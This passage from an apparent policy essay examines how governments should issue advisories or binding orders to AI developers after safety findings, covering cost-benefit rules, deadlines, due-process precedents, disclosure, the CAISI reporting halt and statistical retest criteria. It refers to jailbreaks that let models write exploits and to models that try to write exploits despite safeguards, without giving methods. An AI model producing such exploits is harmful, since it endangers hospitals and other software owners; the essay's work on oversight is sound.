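The third step in the case for advice is that threats make developers less open. In Britain and the United States, government testers depend on companies' cooperation, and a company may cooperate less if it expects a shutdown to follow. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but the incentive to hold back is obvious. That incentive is weaker in the European Union, where the law gives the Commission a right to evaluate models. A government could protect openness by promising not to punish developers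 for weaknesses they report promptly, though it might still have to restrict their models.

One argument for orders is that a developer doesn't bear all the harm its model can cause. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, the patients suffer, and most of them have no contract with the developer. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore take too much risk, although lawsuits and bad publicity make it bear some of the harm. This is a good reason not to let the developer's judgment always be final, but it doesn't establish that the government's would be better.

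Competition is a stronger argument for a binding order. A developer that delays a model on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. An order that covers every model with the same capability can solve this problem. An order to only one company leaves it unsolved, and may make it worse by sending that company's users to a rival with weaker safeguards. The June letter covered only Anthropic, so this argument does little to support it.

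Finally, it can be easier to hold officials to account for an order than for an informal warning, because an order names a law, an official and a requirement. But this depends on the law behind the order. The Commerce letter was private at first, gave no facts and was almost immune from review, so it had few of these advantages.

For most findings, these arguments favor starting with advice that the developer must answer, and keeping the power to issue an order in reserve. That power makes every recommendation a mild threat. This is tolerable if a statute defines when officials may use the power and lets the developer appeal, because the developer can then judge how seriously to take the threat. The government should be ready to go straight to an order when a delay of even a few days could lead to deaths, or when the developer has already refused without a good reason.

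### When an order is worth its cost

A simple rule can help with that decision. Let *p* be the probability that the harm happens if the government does nothing, *L* the loss that the order would avert in that case, and *C* the cost of the order. The order is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a jailbreak lets users of a hosted model write exploits for hospital software. Ordering the model offline for two weeks would cost its users and developer $200 million, including the work that defenders couldn't do. A serious attack would do $8 billion of damage, but the shutdown would avert only $5 billion of it because attackers have other tools. The order is therefore worth it only if the chance of an attack is above 4% ($200 million divided by $5 billion). At 10%, it would avert an expected $500 million of damage, but at 1%, only $50 million.

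To do the calculation, both sides have to state what they disagree about. In June, when Anthropic said that other models could do the same things, it was claiming that *L* was small. Officials who feared foreign military use were arguing that *p* and *L* were large, but neither side published numbers.

However, the rule compares an order only with doing nothing, and the government can usually do something cheaper. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10% and the developer would respond to advice by repairing the filter in two days, with the model still online. If the repair costs $10 million and removes 80% of the expected loss, $100 million of expected loss remains. A shutdown would cost about $190 million more than the repair and avert at most that remaining $100 million. It would therefore be a mistake even though it satisfies the rule, unless the developer would ignore the advice.

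Often nobody knows *p* to within a factor of ten. If the experts' estimates run from 1% to 10%, they fall on both sides of the 4% break-even point, and the government can't decide by the rule alone. It can still use the rule to work out which evidence would be worth having. For example, evidence that criminals were already sharing the jailbreak would probably push the estimate well above 4%.

The rule works worst for the largest dangers. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify shutting down almost any product. But nobody can rule out a chance that small for any frontier model, so the rule would justify shutting them all down. Some critics of AI development would accept that conclusion. A government that doesn't accept it needs evidence specific to the model before it includes a catastrophe in the calculation.

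If thousands of people have already downloaded an open-weight model, *L* may be close to zero however dangerous the model is, because an order can't recall the copies.

A favorable calculation also doesn't give an official any legal power. It omits harm to later cases, such as developers sharing less with testers after seeing a rival punished. An official could add a figure for that harm to *C*, but it would be a guess.

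## When the notice is sent, who else sees it and how it is closed

In June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its launch, which delayed the public release by about two weeks. The government restricted Anthropic's Fable three days after launch, and people who were already using the model lost access overnight. The two messages also differed in force, but the timing alone made Anthropic's more disruptive to obey.

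### Before release, after release and inside the company

A notice usually causes the least disruption before release, because nobody depends on the model yet. But it can come too early, since a jailbreak of an unfinished filter may no longer matter by launch. Findings about capabilities usually stay true for longer, so testers can report them immediately and retest the safeguards once the developer has a version it means to release.

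For an open-weight model, the last useful time to send a notice is just before the developer publishes the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put its Kimi K3 model online on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23 the British and American institutes released their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. On average it completed 17 of the network's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits. Four days was enough time to postpone the upload but probably not to retrain the model. The institutes made no request of Moonshot in the report, and neither government could easily have ordered a Chinese company to act.

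A model that a developer uses only for its own work can still do harm if someone steals the weights, an employee misuses it or it acts outside its task. Cutting off outside customers or improving a filter on public traffic would not address these dangers, so the notice should deal with security, staff access and containment.

The government may not know that such a model exists. The access period in the June executive order is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so a model with no planned release has no date to count from.

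### Setting a deadline

A notice should set separate deadlines for limiting access and for repairing the fault, because a developer may be able to limit access within hours but need weeks for the repair. Anthropic says that it had 90 minutes to act in June and that the government accepted its repairs more than two weeks later, so the 90 minutes could only have been a deadline for taking the models down.

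The date for limiting access depends on how fast harm could spread. If criminals are already trading a jailbreak, every hour matters. If one research team found it after weeks of work and has told only the developer, the model can probably stay online during the repair. The government should move faster when the harm would be permanent, as with a released virus, than when it can be fixed, as with a stolen password.

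The developer usually knows best how long a repair will take. The government could give it two days to propose a repair date, and set one itself if the proposal is unreasonable. CERT/CC's 45-day wait is a poor guide for hosted models, because the developer can change the model for every user at once.

A partial restriction makes a short deadline easier to meet. The developer could stop the model from writing exploits, allow that work only for verified customers, or send risky requests to an older model. Officials should first ask whether the developer can carry out the restriction. Anthropic, for example, could not carry out the June limit on foreign access.

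Restrictions also lose value as other models catch up. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on June 16, had hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reports that the UK institute found the gap between open and closed models had shrunk during the year.

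An order that keeps a hosted model away from attackers may therefore delay them by only a few months. That is enough for a two-week repair, but a six-month order might mostly hurt defenders. The lag between open and closed models is only a rough guide, since an open model can match an older closed one and still be far behind the newest. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

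### Acting before a hearing

American courts have long let officials act in an emergency before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city health officials wanted to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The warehouse company argued that it was entitled to a hearing first. The Supreme Court held that a hearing afterward was enough, because the owner could sue and recover damages if the meat turned out to be sound. Such a lawsuit would be harder to win today, since officials have broad immunity from paying damages.

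*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) supplies the modern test. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without an oral hearing. To decide whether it should have held one first, the Supreme Court weighed three things:

- how much the person stood to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake, and how much an extra step would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra step.

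Eldridge lost, partly because he could have a full hearing later and get back pay if he won. An AI developer may have a better argument on this point, because winning a later hearing would not bring back customers who had switched to a rival. The risk of a mistake was also considerable in June, when the two sides disagreed about what other models could do. A page of written reasons and a day to reply might have exposed an error without much delay. But if officials had evidence that a foreign spy agency was about to use the jailbreak, even a day could have been too long.

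Eldridge also received more in writing than Anthropic says it received. Before stopping his benefits, the agency sent him its reasons and invited a written reply. As with *Ralls*, though, it is unclear whether these protections apply to export limits.

If officials act before holding a hearing, they have to hold one soon afterward. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but faulted the state for not guaranteeing a prompt hearing, since a trainer could serve the whole suspension before getting one. The June controls lasted 18 days, longer than the trainer's suspension.

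Congress set clearer limits in the surface mining law of 1977, which the Court upheld in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). Federal inspectors who find an imminent danger to the public must order the mining to stop at once. If the operator asks for temporary relief, the Interior Department has five days to answer. The order expires after 30 days unless there has been a public hearing at or near the mine. An AI law could copy both time limits. The expiry date would prevent the government from leaving an order in place by doing nothing.

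### Who else needs to know

| Audience | What they need | Main risk of telling them |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers | The jailbreak, to try on their own models | It leaks, or they use the news to win customers |
| Cloud hosts | Which version to switch off, and when | Some hosts sell competing models |
| Customers | When access will change and what will still work | Attackers among them hurry to use the model |
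| Allied testing institutes | The method and prompts, to check the result | Secret test tasks reach more people |
| Investors | The likely effect on the business | The share price falls over a mistaken finding |
| The public | What the danger is and whether it continues | Attackers learn which model to try |

Other developers have the best claim to the technical details. The government can limit the commercial damage by sending them the prompts without naming the model that failed, though they may guess which one it was. When a jailbreak has led a model to find real software flaws, as Amazon's did, the owners of that software need to hear about them too. The June executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, also called for a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies would check software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. The clearinghouse could pass on flaws like these, although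 the order doesn't assign it to handle jailbreaks.

Many customers reach a model through a cloud host, so switching off the developer's service may not be enough. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable on the platforms it controls. A host that runs its own service needs to get the same instructions at the same time as the developer.

Customers seldom need to see the finding. After the June shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every program that might use a frontier model, disable or reroute any connection to a restricted one, and record when access stopped and what replaced it. A customer can do most of this knowing only the model's name and the time of the change. Deciding whether to warn customers in advance is harder. A day's warning would let a hospital arrange a substitute, but it would also give an attacker another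 day to use the model.

An allied institute can check a finding without answering to the government that made it, but involving the institute may be a problem for the developer. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release and might have objected if CAISI had shared its results with that institute. The notice should therefore list whom the government has told and whom the developer may tell.

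### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that days after CAISI announced its new testing agreements in May 2026, its staff were ordered, without explanation, to take the page down. On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the new executive order.

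According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's report, the instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which didn't explain the pause.

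The halt was not complete at first, since CAISI released its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, that summer. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and complained that its latest work on Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that by November the center had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent head and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to findings being softened to suit the industry, while others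 think it could bring the center more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Some of the criticism came from the president's own party. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) contains a letter in which Budd, a Republican, asks the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argues that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

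Concern about misuse is a good reason to withhold jailbreaks and dangerous answers, but a weaker one to withhold overall scores for models already on sale, because attackers can try those models themselves. Publishing reports only on Chinese models also gives buyers one-sided information. The summary of the Kimi K3 report gives American results only as an average, which does little to help a hospital choose between two American models.

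### What investors must hear

American law requires a listed company's regular reports to cover certain subjects, including major risks and any significant legal proceedings that the company knows a government agency is considering. The company doesn't have to announce every important fact immediately, but it must not mislead investors about *material* facts, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

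Courts decide whether a possible event is material by weighing its probability against its size. A 5% chance of losing a product that earns half the company's revenue could be material, but a jailbreak that engineers repair in a day usually isn't. Companies must report certain listed events within four business days. The list has no category for government notices as such, and its category for cybersecurity incidents would seldom fit a jailbreak.

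Silence becomes risky when it makes another statement misleading. In 2018 Google found that a bug had exposed private data from its Google+ social network. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over those statements, even though Google had fixed the bug. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it warned investors that it *might* receive a serious notice when it had already received one.

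The rules are stricter for a company about to go public. If its registration statement, which includes the prospectus for buyers, leaves out a material fact it should contain, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic was preparing to go public during the June dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's latest funding round, in May, had valued it at $965 billion.

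In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the June restrictions and the shutdown and warns that similar actions could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company also warns of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on safety, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Investors thus learned about the dispute in Anthropic's words. Drug companies left most of FDA's criticisms out of their press releases, so the government has some reason to provide its own summary.

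Investors need to know how the notice affects the business, but they don't need the jailbreak prompts. The government could put the restrictions and deadlines in a part of the notice that the developer may publish. If the finding is classified, the government should tell the developer what it may disclose. Otherwise the developer's lawyers may have to choose between breaking a secrecy law and misleading shareholders.

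### Conditions for closing a notice

The June 12 letter, as reported, set no standard for ending the controls. Anthropic could have blocked the technique Amazon reported, stopped Fable from writing any exploits, or started checking its customers' nationality, but it couldn't tell from the letter which would be enough.

Without a written standard, a developer can't know when it has complied. It may make the repair too strict and block useful work, or try a modest repair and wait to hear whether it is enough. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic's first changes fell short or the government raised its demands.

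When Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 was cleared for American organizations and that the company would "coordinate with the government" on expanding access to other partners, according to MLex (2026). Anthropic still planned to consult officials about who could use the model, even though the license requirement had ended. A close-out should state whether any such understanding remains and, if so, when it ends.

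*Exit criteria*, the conditions for closing a notice, should name a test and a passing result. If the government wants good evidence that the reported jailbreak now succeeds less than 1% of the time, it could require 300 independent attempts without a success. But a repair that cut the rate to 0.1% would still fail that test about 26% of the time by chance.

A fairer test would make 500 attempts and allow one success. A poor repair that left the rate at 1% would pass about 4% of the time, and the excellent one would pass about 91% of the time. The extra 200 attempts should cost far less than keeping a good model offline.

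Officials may not know what repair would be adequate when they send the notice, but they can set a provisional standard and a date for the final one. The standard should allow a different remedy that works equally well, as aviation directives do. If the finding is wrong, the government should withdraw the notice, since closing it as "resolved" would imply that there had been a fault.

### Retests, updates and appeals

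The original testers can usually retest a repair fastest, because they have the prompts and tools. They also have some interest in defending their original finding, and their superiors may want the case closed or kept open for political reasons. Their verdict should be enough for an advisory notice. If a failed retest would keep a model offline, a second team should repeat the test. The government should commit to a deadline for the result, perhaps five working days after the developer submits its repair. Otherwise a small institute's backlog could keep a repaired model offline for weeks.

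The notice's close-out should name the model version it covers. The developer can then run the closing test on each update and tell the government if the result gets worse. The developer should also report changes that could undo the repair, such as looser filters or new tools for the model. A new model needs its own test, because an older model's passing result is weak evidence about a new one. These duties should have an end date, since freely available models may eventually have the same capability.

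A developer might appeal against the finding, the remedy or a refusal to close the case. If the dispute is about whether a jailbreak still works, both sides can watch a new test. Someone who had no part in the notice should decide whether the danger justifies a shutdown, because that is a matter of judgment. The June letter, as reported, offered no independent appeal.

An order may have to stay in force during the appeal if the model could cause severe, permanent harm. In other cases, a partial restriction could replace it while someone outside the agency reviews the evidence.
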